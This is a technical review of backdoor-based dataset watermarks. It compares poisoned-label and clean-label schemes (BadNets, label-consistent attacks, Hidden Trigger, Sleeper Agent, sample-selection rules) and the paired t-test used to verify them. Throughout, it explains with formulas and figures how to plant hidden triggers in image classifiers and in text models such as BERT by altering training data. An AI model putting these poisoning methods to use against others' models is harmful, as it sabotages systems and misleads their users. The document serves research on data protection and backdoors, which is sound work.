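# Clean-label and poisoned-label backdoor watermarks for datasets: how easily they are found and how well they prove use

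## How a backdoor can mark a dataset

A backdoor watermark lets the owner of a dataset check whether someone has trained a machine-learning model on it. Before publishing the data, the owner alters a small share of the examples. A model trained on the altered data works normally on ordinary inputs but reacts in an unusual, prearranged way to a secret pattern called the trigger. The owner can later add the trigger to fresh inputs, send them to a suspect model and look for the reaction. The method comes from backdoor attacks, a form of sabotage that security researchers described in 2017. In the two main versions, the altered examples either carry labels that are wrong for their content (poisoned-label) or keep the right ones (clean-label). The choice affects how easily a user of the data can spot the altered examples and how dependably the owner can show that a model learned from them.

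### The owner's position

People who publish datasets often attach conditions. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used throughout computer vision, allows use "only for non-commercial research and educational purposes". In the licence audit *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), 19.0% of the datasets carried a non-commercial restriction, but hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face listed no licence for roughly 70% of the same collection. Licences are even harder to follow once a dataset goes into a model and the model goes into an application, because someone looking at the finished application can't see the training data. Another audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), mapped 124,278 such chains from dataset to model to application.

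Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, set out the situation that most later work assumes. The owner releases a dataset, and a user trains a commercial model on it without permission. The owner has only black-box access to the model, so they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters or learn anything about the training. The model returns either a probability for every class or, in the harder case, only a single label.

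Older ways of protecting data don't fit this case. Encryption would lock out legitimate users too. An ordinary digital watermark shows who made an image, but the user releases only a model, not the images. Differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that single examples leave little trace, requires control of the training, which the dataset's owner doesn't have. Recent work addresses the same situation. *X-Mark* (2026) is a clean-label watermark for medical images, and *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to unlabeled images.

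### The BadNets attack

A classifier is a function f with many adjustable parameters θ that turns an input x into a class. Training takes N examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and looks for the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

min over θ of (1/N) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss L grows as the prediction moves further from the label. Its formula has no term that favours the features a person would use. If a white square in the corner predicts the label "dog" across the training set, relying on the square lowers the loss just as relying on ears and fur does.

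In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe an attack on a customer who pays an outside party to train a network or downloads a ready-made one. The dishonest trainer stamps a small pattern on copies of some training images, changes their labels and trains on the mixture. In the first experiment, on handwritten digits, the pattern could be as small as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every unaltered image. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On unaltered digits, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honest network with 99.5% accuracy, so a customer who tested only on clean images would notice nothing. On digits with the pixel, the networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

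The backdoor worked less well on traffic signs. With a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it note on it, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

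The attacker in BadNets runs the training. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change settings such as the step size and the batch size before the training error would settle. A dataset owner can't adjust these settings, because someone else trains the model later, on their own computers, with an architecture and a schedule that the owner never learns. So BadNets did not by itself establish that altering the data would be enough to implant a backdoor.

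Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, sort backdoor attacks by whether the attacker has to control only the data, other parts of the training as well, or the finished model. Someone who publishes a dataset can use only the attacks that work through the data alone. Developers who watermark their own models have more options, since they can also add terms to the loss or extra modules during training.

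### From attack to watermark

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, a short workshop paper, first put such an attack to this use. The owner picks a target class, which is the class a marked model should predict when it sees the trigger, and a trigger that has nothing to do with that class. Then the owner takes a small sample of the images and alters each one:

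x′ = (1 − λ) ⊗ x + λ ⊗ t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern, ⊗ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ sets how opaque the trigger is at each pixel. Where λ is 0, the image is unchanged. A value of 1 inside the patch gives the solid stamp of BadNets, and a value of 0.2 gives a faint overlay, called a blended trigger. Every altered image gets the label of the target class and replaces its original, so the dataset keeps its size. The marking rate in this scheme is the share of the whole dataset that the owner has altered.

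The owner publishes the altered version and keeps the trigger and the target class secret. A user who trains a model on it in the ordinary way unintentionally teaches the model to link the two. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it test images from classes other than the target class, each once plain and once with the trigger. The owner then uses a paired statistical test to determine whether the trigger raises the model's probability for the target class by more than a set amount.

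What would make such a scheme good? In the longer 2022 paper, Li and colleagues turn two of the owner's wishes into inequalities. Let f be a model trained on the original data and f̂ one trained on the marked data. The first wish is that marking should cost little accuracy:

BA(f) − BA(f̂) < ζ

BA is benign accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The two models' outputs on triggered inputs should also differ by an average distance of more than some η, so that a test can reliably detect the difference. The remaining goal, that users should not notice the marks, is not expressed as an inequality, only as advice to keep the marking rate small and the altered examples natural. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) sets similar goals and also describes stealth in words. This is one reason to be more careful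 with claims about stealth in this literature than with claims about accuracy.

The usual measure of how well a mark has taken hold is the trigger success rate. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give the cleanest definition:

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class | y ≠ target class ]

T adds the trigger and y is the true label. The condition on the right excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Without it, an accurate but unmarked model would score close to 10% on ten equally common classes, just by classifying those inputs correctly. The workshop paper defines its rate as accuracy on a test set in which every image has the trigger, and does not mention the exclusion, which hardly changes rates near 100%.

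### The poisoned-label baseline

The table gives the main image results for solid triggers. Rows with a 5% marking rate come from the workshop paper, and rows with a 10% rate come from the longer paper. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are common image networks.

| Data and model | Marking rate (share of whole dataset) | Trigger | Benign accuracy, unmarked → marked (%) | Trigger success rate (%) |
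|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5% | black line | 92.21 → 91.63 | 99.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5% | white square | 92.21 → 91.86 | 97.47 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 5% | black line | 98.35 → 97.76 | 94.70 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 5% | white square | 98.35 → 97.82 | 79.37 |
| GTSRB, VGG-19 | 5% | white square | 97.06 → 96.83 | 74.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | line | 92.13 → 91.93 | 99.66 |
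| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | cross | 92.13 → 91.92 | 100 |
| ImageNet (200 classes), ResNet-18 | 10% | line | 85.68 → 84.43 | 95.87 |
| ImageNet (200 classes), ResNet-18 | 10% | cross | 85.68 → 84.71 | 99.65 |

So altered data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor, at least in models that these researchers trained themselves in a standard way. Accuracy drops by well under one percentage point on the small images and about one point on ImageNet. The choice of trigger matters, since a 3×3 white square works well on CIFAR-10 but much less well on traffic signs. Fainter triggers can also be less effective. With the blended version of the white square, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.47% to 84.99% for ResNet-18 and from 96.78% to 77.68% for VGG-19.

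A trigger success rate of 74% was still enough for verification. In the workshop paper, Li and colleagues checked each marked model 100 times, using 100 images each time, and every check came out positive. All of those models had been trained on marked data, so the checks don't measure how often the test would wrongly flag a model that hadn't. The longer paper also tested models trained on unmarked data, and the trigger barely changed the probability they gave the target class.

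The longer paper also varied the marking rate. Marking more examples raised the trigger success rate and, in most cases, lowered benign accuracy. Almost all the attacks still had high success rates when only 1% of the whole dataset was marked, which is 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

Watermarking seems less harmless when the data are not images. In tests on IMDB film reviews, the trigger was an inserted word or sentence, and 10% of the whole dataset was marked. The trigger success rate was at least 99.8%, but one trigger word lowered the benign accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of text network, from 85.48% to 83.31%. Li and colleagues describe the losses on text as below 1%, although this drop exceeds two percentage points. The largest drop was on a set of graphs drawn from Reddit discussions, where benign accuracy fell from 51.6% to 45.0%.

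An independent re-test found a larger loss of accuracy on images as well. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) marked 10% of CIFAR-10 in the BadNets manner. Benign accuracy fell by 7.67 points for ResNet-18 and 2.46 for VGG-19, whereas Li and colleagues had found losses of a fraction of a point. The reason for the difference is unclear. ResNet-18 scored 91.09% without marks, 83.88% with 1% of the images marked and 83.42% with 10% marked. If the marked images caused the loss, ten times as many should presumably have caused a larger one. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Du and colleagues trained their models. Still, an owner can't choose how a user trains a model, and the small losses in the table were measured under one set of conditions.

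### One class, two kinds of mark

Suppose the target class is "dog" and the trigger is a white square in the corner. For a poisoned-label watermark, the owner adds the square to a photograph of a cat and changes the label from "cat" to "dog". For a clean-label watermark, the owner adds the square to a photograph of a dog and keeps the label, but also changes the pixels slightly to make the dog harder for a model to recognise. Without that change, a model could recognise the dog itself and would be unlikely to learn the square. To verify either watermark, the owner adds the square to new pictures of cats, ships and horses and checks whether the model classifies them as "dog".

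The two kinds of watermark differ in what a person would see on opening the file. Tsipras and colleagues, who developed the clean-label attack, print examples of both with "bird" as the target class. The poisoned-label images are clearly of other things, and each has a black-and-white pattern in the corner. The clean-label images show somewhat distorted birds with a fainter trigger.

Papers do not use the terms "clean-label" and "poisoned-label" consistently. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey by a separate group, lists the relabelling scheme of the 2020 workshop paper under "clean-label watermarking", even though the scheme depends on wrong labels. Both kinds of watermark also have untargeted variants, in which the trigger should make the model err without sending every input to one class.

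The two kinds also differ in how many examples the owner can mark, which makes marking rates easy to misread. A poisoned-label owner can use examples from every class, while a clean-label owner who follows the procedure of Tang and colleagues can use only those in the target class. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so if dogs are the target class, marking 500 of them marks 1% of the whole dataset but 10% of the class. In the 200-class ImageNet subset, each class makes up 0.5% of the data, so a clean-label owner who marked every image in the target class could not reach the 1% at which most of the poisoned-label marks still worked.

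## How a trigger is taught without changing a label

A classifier can learn to recognise correctly labelled dogs from the dogs themselves, so it is unlikely to learn to use a white square in the corner of the image. Most clean-label watermarks address this by making the marked dogs harder to recognise, or by marking dogs that are already hard to recognise. Other methods leave the trigger out of the training images and change the pixels so that the picture has the same effect on the network as a triggered one would.

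### Why a correct label teaches so little

A very small model is enough to put numbers on the problem. Suppose it gives only two answers, "dog" and "not dog". It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results into a score s, and turns the score into a probability for "dog":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The logistic loss on an example with the label "dog" is −log p. Its slope with respect to the weight w of a feature x is

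∂L/∂w = −(1 − p) · x

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If the trigger is a feature that equals 1 when present and 0 otherwise, each marked example raises the trigger's weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the example's label.

| Marked example, labelled "dog" | Probability of "dog" from its content alone | Pull on the trigger's weight | Score the trigger must add to reach 0.98 |
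|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 0.02 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Dog altered to be hard to recognise | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.3 |

One cat image mislabelled as a dog affects training as much as 49 ordinary dog images. A correctly labelled dog image can have most of that effect if it is altered so that the model's predicted probability of "dog" falls to 0.2.

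The last column matters for verification, where the owner needs the trigger to make the model classify a cat as a "dog". Suppose training changes only the trigger's weight and continues until each kind of marked example reaches 0.98 for "dog". A trigger learned from mislabelled cats then raises a new cat from 0.02 to 0.98, one learned from altered dogs raises it to 0.80, and one learned from ordinary dogs leaves it at 0.02. So even a well-made clean-label mark may produce a weaker response than a mislabelled one, because the model never had to learn that the trigger outweighs a clear picture of a cat.

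These pulls are for a model that already classifies well. At the start of training, p is near 0.5 for every example, and a correctly labelled dog with the trigger pulls as hard as any other example. But in the same training steps, thousands of unmarked dogs strengthen the weights for ears and fur, so p rises and the pull weakens before the trigger's weight has grown much. As the model gets better at recognising cats, it gives a mislabelled cat's false label a lower probability, so that example's pull stays high until the trigger's weight has grown enough to compensate. The factor 1 − p also applies to deep networks, although they are not linear. With the usual loss for several classes, it is the size of the gradient on the score of the example's label.

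Tsipras and colleagues built their attack on this property of the loss. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain why wrong labels work so well. A mislabelled example from another class shares few features with the target class, so it is hard to learn by default. The model can fit a random example from the target class using the features it shares with the rest of that class.

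Adding the trigger to correctly labelled images and changing nothing else mostly fails, as the argument predicts. When Tsipras and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, marking 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 images, the trigger success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With wrong labels, about 75 marked images were enough. Subtler triggers also failed in a test described in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023), which used 100 ImageNet classes and two attacks that normally rely on wrong labels. WaNet warps the image slightly, and ISSBA adds a different faint pattern to each image. With correct labels, neither attack planted a backdoor in either of the two networks tested, even with 80% of the target class marked.

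Correct labels don't always stop a model from learning a plain trigger. On tabular data, where the trigger was an unusual value in a single column, the attack still worked with correct labels but needed more marked rows. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), 37 mislabelled rows were enough for one model on a set of forest-cover records, while a similar result took about 121 correctly labelled rows. On two other datasets, correct labels required about twice the marking rate. Even on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues reached 78.3% with 1,000 plain marked images chosen at random, far above what the 2019 experiment would suggest. The trigger pattern and the training recipe evidently matter as well as the labels.

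### Making the marked images harder to classify

Tsipras and colleagues address this problem by altering each chosen image so that its content predicts the label poorly, then adding the trigger. They call this a label-consistent attack because a person should still agree with the label. They alter the images in two ways.

In the more successful one, the owner takes a surrogate model with parameters θ and looks for the nearby image on which that model does worst:

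x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The label y stays correct throughout, and ε limits how far the image may move. The search, called projected gradient descent, repeats two operations. First it moves the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Then it checks the distance from the original. If the new image x′ lies further away than ε, the projection step brings it back to the edge of the permitted region:

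x′ ← x + ε · (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖

This form of the projection is for Euclidean distance. If the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the projection clips every value that has moved too far. Tsipras and colleagues ran 100 steps, each 1.5% of ε long, so the search could reach the edge of the allowed region and then move along it. They chose ε = 300 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, would shift each value by about 5 levels.

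The surrogate is an adversarially trained model, meaning one trained on images perturbed to cause errors. Perturbations made against such a model tend to contain visible features of another class. For example, an altered dog image may show a hint of a cat's face, which conflicts with its "dog" label, and the trigger has to overcome that conflict. When Tang and colleagues later turned the attack into a dataset watermark, they also perturbed the images before adding the trigger.

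The second way uses a generative adversarial network, a model G that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. The owner finds the z₁ whose output best matches the image to be marked and the z₂ that best matches an image from a different class, then generates a picture part of the way between them:

x = G((1 − a) · z₁ + a · z₂)

Here a is the share taken from the wrong class, which Tsipras and colleagues set at 0.2. (Their printed formula swaps the two weights, but their example pictures fit this version.) Matching each image takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent, and they trained a separate generator for each pair of classes.

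Interpolation worked less well than perturbation, probably because the generated images are blurry. A model can fit them by learning that the trigger means "dog" when nothing else is visible, and that rule fails on a sharp test photograph of a ship. This explanation fits the table above. To check it, Tsipras and colleagues added random noise to the marked images instead. A little noise made the trigger easier to teach, but a lot of noise made the attack fail. Apparently the content has to be misleading rather than just missing.

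With a fully visible trigger and a perturbation of ε = 300, 75 marked images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the whole dataset) gave a trigger success rate above 50% for half of the target classes. The plain attack had no effect with fewer than 300 images. These first models were trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping images during training. With augmentation, a trigger in one corner became nearly useless, since a crop could cut it off or a flip could move it. A dataset owner cannot control whether users augment the data, so this would have made the method unworkable as a watermark. Copying the pattern into all four corners solved the problem, and augmentation then raised the success rate, perhaps because it makes the ordinary features harder to learn.

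A fainter trigger needs more marked images. When the pattern changed pixel values by only 16 levels out of 255, 75 images of dogs were too few and 300 worked. With the four-corner version, augmentation and this faint trigger, roughly 300 images were the minimum across the classes, which is 6% of the target class and 0.6% of the dataset. Tsipras and colleagues also found that the trigger can be stronger at test time than in the training data. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the same pattern at full strength succeeded on nearly all of them. This is useful to an owner, who has to hide the trigger only in the published images and can verify a model with any inputs.

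Benign accuracy stayed at about 92% with augmentation and 87% without it, except when Tsipras and colleagues marked all 5,000 images of the target class. The model then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class whenever the trigger was absent. A dataset owner therefore can't make up for a weak mark by marking every image in the class.

They also tested the mechanism directly by tracking the loss on 300 marked images of cars during training. With the trigger in place, the loss was as low as on unmarked images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout. So the model had learned to detect the trigger but not to recognise the altered cars. This supports the explanation more strongly than the success rates do, because it rules out the possibility that the model learned both.

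They avoided wrong labels because a simple filter can expose some of them. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 in which 100 images had the trigger and a wrong label. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were marked, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one. A person looking through those 300 would see several obvious errors, such as a ship labeled "airplane", and would have good reason to look further. The filter still missed about 80 of the 100, so it is better at raising suspicion than at cleaning the data. Clean-label images may also rank high, since the owner has deliberately made them hard to classify, but they are protected because a person who inspects them finds nothing wrong with the label.

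Most of these experiments assume that whoever makes the marks knows the final model's architecture and training procedure, but a dataset owner knows neither. In a harder test, the surrogate was a VGG-style network trained on different images, and the final model was a ResNet. The marks worked less well but still clearly better than the plain attack.

### Marks that never show the trigger

The label-consistent attack still puts the trigger into the published images, where a careful user might notice the same pattern in hundreds of files. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes a way to leave the trigger out of those images. The method relies on an image's features, the internal numbers a network computes from the image before its last layer assigns a class. Two images that look quite different can have nearly the same features.

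The owner picks a source class, say cats, and a target class, say dogs. Let x be a picture of a dog, s a picture of a cat, T(s) the cat with the trigger on it, and φ the part of the network that computes the features. The altered picture z is the solution to

minimise ‖φ(z) − φ(T(s))‖², with every pixel value of z within 16 levels of x

A person sees z as a dog with the correct label, but the last layer receives almost the same input for z as for a cat with the trigger. Training on z with the label "dog" therefore moves the boundary between the classes until cats with the trigger fall on the dog side, although no training image contains the trigger.

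A single pair (x, s) would teach the model about one cat with the trigger in one position. To make the trigger work across cats and positions, Saha and colleagues create 100 altered images together. In each round they draw a fresh set of cats, put the trigger at a random place on each, match each altered dog to the cat closest to it in features, and take one projected gradient step to bring the features of each pair closer. The 5,000 rounds took about five minutes on one graphics card.

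They tested these on classifiers that separate two ImageNet classes, adding 100 marked images to 800 ordinary ones of the target class. Accuracy on source images with the trigger fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. Accuracy with the trigger was 60.5% with 50 marked images and 21.4% with 400. BadNets marks, which use wrong labels and visible triggers, gave 55.5% and 22.3% for the same numbers of images, so hiding the trigger and keeping the labels hardly weakened the marks here.

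But the set-up was unusually favourable. In these experiments, the user starts from a pretrained AlexNet and trains only its last layer, and the owner computes φ with the same network. An owner would therefore need a surrogate identical to the pretrained model the user will later build on, which is hard to guess. The mark fades when φ can change. In a variant that matched features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% after retraining only the last layer and 64.6% after retraining the last three.

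A trigger also succeeds more often when it has to work on only one source class. In a task with 20 classes, 400 marked images gave a trigger success rate of 69.3% for one source class and 30.7% for all of them. Images from 19 classes with the trigger added have features too varied for a few hundred altered dog images to cover. An owner with this kind of mark would do better to run the verification on images from a single class.

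Sleeper Agent removes the need for a frozen network. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, start from what the owner really wants, which is a two-level problem. The user will choose parameters that minimise the loss on the published data. The owner wants to choose small changes δ to some of the images so that those parameters also have a low value of

L_adv(θ) = average over source-class images x of L(F(T(x); θ), target class)

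where F is the network. L_adv is the loss the model would have if every source image with the trigger were supposed to belong to the target class, so a low value means a working backdoor. Solving this exactly would mean differentiating through the user's entire training run for every small change in δ, which is out of reach for deep networks.

They replace it with a condition on single training steps. A step on the marked images changes the parameters by −η∇L_train, where η is the step size and L_train is the loss on those images with their correct labels. To a first approximation, L_adv then changes by

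−η · (∇L_train · ∇L_adv)

If the two gradients point the same way, every step that the user takes to fit the marked images also installs the backdoor. So the owner adjusts δ to minimise

A = 1 − (∇L_train · ∇L_adv) / (‖∇L_train‖ ‖∇L_adv‖)

which is 0 when the directions agree perfectly and 1 when they have nothing to do with each other. No pixel value may change by more than 16 levels. As in Hidden Trigger, the pattern itself never appears in the data.

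All of these gradients come from a surrogate model, and this method depends on the surrogate more than the others do. The owner trains the surrogate on the clean dataset, then optimises δ for about 250 steps. A surrogate trained only on clean data soon becomes a poor approximation of a model trained on the marked data, so Souri and colleagues retrain it at regular intervals on the current marked version. They also choose the images with the largest gradients to mark. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the whole dataset marked, the basic method succeeded on 34.0% of triggered source images. Retraining alone raised this to 59.4%, choosing the images alone raised it to 63.5%, and the two together raised it to 85.3%.

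Success depends heavily on how many images carry a mark, even when the surrogate and the final model share an architecture:

| Marked images (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Share of whole dataset | Share of target class | Trigger success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.7 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.8 |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.5 |
| 400 | 0.8% | 8% | 81.4 |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.3 |

The rates are for images from one source class, and they vary widely with the pair of classes. Benign accuracy barely changed. Limiting pixel changes to 8 levels instead of 16, however, sharply lowers the rate in the last row, to 37.3%.

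The results are much worse when the owner doesn't know the user's architecture. Marks made with a single ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 29.1% of the time on MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, and 32.0% on VGG11. Using several surrogates of different kinds helps: the success rate averaged 53.6% over three networks when the user's architecture was not among the surrogates, and 73.3% when it was. It therefore seems worth including every architecture that a user is likely to choose, since the owner trains the surrogates only once, before publication.

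Souri and colleagues also tested the two older methods on networks trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 marked and the same limit of 16 levels. The average success rate was 4.1% for Hidden Trigger and 3.7% for the label-consistent attack, against 80.5% for Sleeper Agent. Hidden Trigger's low rate confirms how much that method depends on the frozen network. The label-consistent result calls for more caution, because Souri and colleagues had to fade that attack's alterations to fit a limit it was not designed for.

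Dataset owners have access to the full dataset, while many attackers do not. Attack papers often treat full access as a generous assumption. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), for instance, presents a clean-label attack that needs only representative examples of the target class. Owners still don't know what model the user will train, or how.

### Choosing which examples to mark

In the small model at the start, the gradient of an example is 1 − p times its features. Souri and colleagues pick the images with the largest gradients, which largely means the images whose correct labels get the lowest probability from the surrogate. Some dogs are hard to recognise even unaltered, because of an odd pose or an unusual background, and a model learns more from a trigger added to one of these images.

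How much can an owner gain from this alone, without changing anything in the image except to add the trigger? Nguyen and colleagues measured it with a selection rule that needs no training. A ready-made network turns each image in the target class into a list of features. The owner then computes each image's average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class:

score(x) = (1/50) · Σ (1 − cosine similarity of x and its neighbour)

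and marks the images with the highest scores, the odd ones out. The table compares this rule with random choice for ResNet-18, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. The patch is the BadNets trigger, the blend is a faint overlay, and the waves are a pattern of faint stripes.

| Data and trigger | 5% of target class: random → selected (%) | 20% of target class: random → selected (%) |
|---|---|---|
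| CIFAR-10, patch | 30.8 → 90.0 | 78.3 → 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 28.9 → 47.7 | 44.3 → 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, waves | 50.3 → 81.7 | 78.5 → 90.5 |
| GTSRB, patch | 5.7 → 6.8 | 6.1 → 21.3 |
| GTSRB, blend | 36.4 → 42.6 | 48.9 → 50.7 |
| GTSRB, waves | 47.6 → 51.8 | 48.7 → 56.6 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the patch to 250 well-chosen images worked better than adding it to 1,000 random ones, with no visible loss of benign accuracy. Much of the plain attack's early failure therefore came from marking easy images. This result may not generalise. On traffic signs, the patch stays weak whatever the owner does, perhaps because signs of one type look very alike and there are few hard examples to find. A variant that used a surrogate trained on unrelated photographs sometimes made the results worse. With the blend on VGG-19, it lowered the success rate on traffic signs from 24.9% to 16.6%.

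An owner who can train a surrogate on the full dataset has better measures of difficulty. One is the number of forgetting events, the times during training when the surrogate gets an example right and later gets it wrong. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, compared several measures on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the whole dataset marked by a patch. Choosing images at random gave a trigger success rate of 37.2%, choosing by loss gave 52.7%, and choosing by forgetting events gave 71.7%. Their own measure, which also ranks an image higher if the surrogate confuses it with a varied mixture of wrong classes, gave 82.1%. It still gave the highest rate when the surrogate and the final model had different architectures.

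Selection helps most when the owner can mark only a few examples. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, marking 0.2% of the dataset at random gave 7.5%, and the best selection gave 80.5%. At 0.5%, the figures were 51.5% and 85.1%. However, the baselines vary between experiments. In another experiment in the same paper, the plain patch on CIFAR-10 at the same 1% scored 20.5% instead of 37.2%. The gaps between selection rules are too large for this variation to explain, but any single percentage could differ in another experiment.

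Wu and colleagues also combined their selection rule with Narcissus and report a success rate of 96.1% from two marked images in CIFAR-10. The success rate alone doesn't show how a model trained on unmarked data reacts to the same trigger, which matters a good deal with so few marks.

Text classifiers show the same pattern. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, as the surrogate. They then marked the target-class texts for which BERT gave the correct label the lowest probability, which are those with the largest 1 − p. With 2% of the whole dataset marked, the average success rate across 48 combinations of four models, three datasets and four kinds of trigger was 67.7%, compared with 42.2% for random choice. The largest gains came where random choice had nearly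 failed. For BERT on film reviews with inserted trigger words, the rate rose from 6.5% to 93.9%.

Selection probably accounts for only part of the average gain. In six of the 48 settings, random choice scored exactly zero, and the benign accuracies suggest that those models had not learned the task at all. One had a benign accuracy of 49.9% on a balanced two-class set, which is about chance. The other five all had exactly 86.0% on a hate-speech set, as a model might if it gave every text the same label. Without these six settings, the average for random choice is 48.2%, and the gain shrinks from about 25 points to about 20. Selection also did not help in some settings. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the inserted words in film reviews scored 5 to 6% with either method, and several LSTM results were slightly worse with selection.

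The surrogate has to resemble the final model here too. When an LSTM was used to select the film reviews to mark with an inserted sentence, the success rate on RoBERTa was 5.0%. When BERT or its smaller version DistilBERT was used instead, the rate was about 90%. The examples that are hard for an older network evidently differ from those that are hard for a newer one.

### The ceiling on the marking rate

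The label-consistent attack, Hidden Trigger and the selection rules described above use only examples that already belong to the target class. If that class has n of the dataset's N examples, the marking rate over the whole dataset can't exceed n/N, a limit that poisoned-label marks don't have.

With two equally common classes, the ceiling on the marking rate is 50% and hardly matters. It falls quickly with more classes. On CIFAR-100 it is 1%, as Wu and colleagues point out. In their work on untargeted watermarks, Li and colleagues compared methods on 50 ImageNet classes, marking 10% of the data for the other methods, but they could mark only 2% for the label-consistent attack. Uneven class sizes can lower the ceiling further. In the forest-cover records, the target class held 6,075 rows, about 1.6% of the training data. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the ceiling is around 0.1%.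 Souri and colleagues marked 0.05% of it, or roughly half of one class. Their trigger success rate was 44% on ResNet-18, and benign accuracy fell by about two points.

In practice an owner has to mark much less than the whole target class, given what happened when Tsipras and colleagues marked an entire class. The owner chooses the target class, so in an uneven dataset they can mark more examples by choosing a common class than a rare one.

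Gradient matching offers a way past the limit. Under objective A, the marked images can come from any class, as long as fitting them with their correct labels pushes the parameters in the right direction. Souri and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by choosing the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes. The trigger success rate was 41.9% with 1% of the dataset marked and 66.5% with 3%, compared with 85.3% at 1% when every marked image came from the target class. Each mark is less effective when the images can come from any class, so this approach is useful mainly when the target class is too small to hold enough marks. The clean-label version of the untargeted watermark by Li and colleagues can also use every class, because it has no target class.

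## What the verification test measures and how strong a trigger it needs

Many clean-label triggers work on only a third or half of the test images. They can still be useful because the owner only has to show that the suspect model reacts to the trigger more often than a model that never saw the marked data. A statistical test can detect a fairly small difference if the owner sends enough queries. The smallest detectable difference depends on the test and varies considerably among the published schemes.

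### Comparing each image with its triggered copy

Suppose the target class is "dog" and the owner has the suspect model's outputs for m pictures of other things, with and without the trigger. For image i, let bᵢ be the probability of "dog" without the trigger and wᵢ the probability with it. The shift is

dᵢ = wᵢ − bᵢ

Some cats look more like dogs than others, and subtracting within each pair removes that variation.

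The owner then tries to reject a null hypothesis, the uninteresting explanation of the results. In the longer 2022 paper, Li and colleagues test whether the average shift exceeds a verification margin τ, so the null hypothesis is that it does not. A paired t-test computes

t = (d̄ − τ) / (s / √m)

where d̄ is the mean of the shifts and s is their standard deviation. The denominator estimates how much d̄ would vary if the owner drew a different set of m images. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this large if the true average shift were only τ. The owner calls the result positive if the p-value falls below a significance level, usually 5%. With 100 images, t must then exceed 1.66. Li and colleagues used 100 images and a margin of 0.2. In the workshop paper of 2020, Li and colleagues called the margin α, a letter that most later papers use for the significance level.

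Untargeted marks have no target class, so the owner measures how far the trigger lowers the probability of the true class. In their work on untargeted watermarks, Li and colleagues set τ to 0.25 and used only images that the suspect model classifies correctly, since the true class's probability has little room to fall on an image the model already gets wrong. This test is more sensitive to ordinary disturbance than the targeted one. Suppose a patch in the corner makes an unmarked ten-class model misclassify 20% of the images, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The probability of the true class falls by about 0.20, while that of any single target class rises by only about 0.02.

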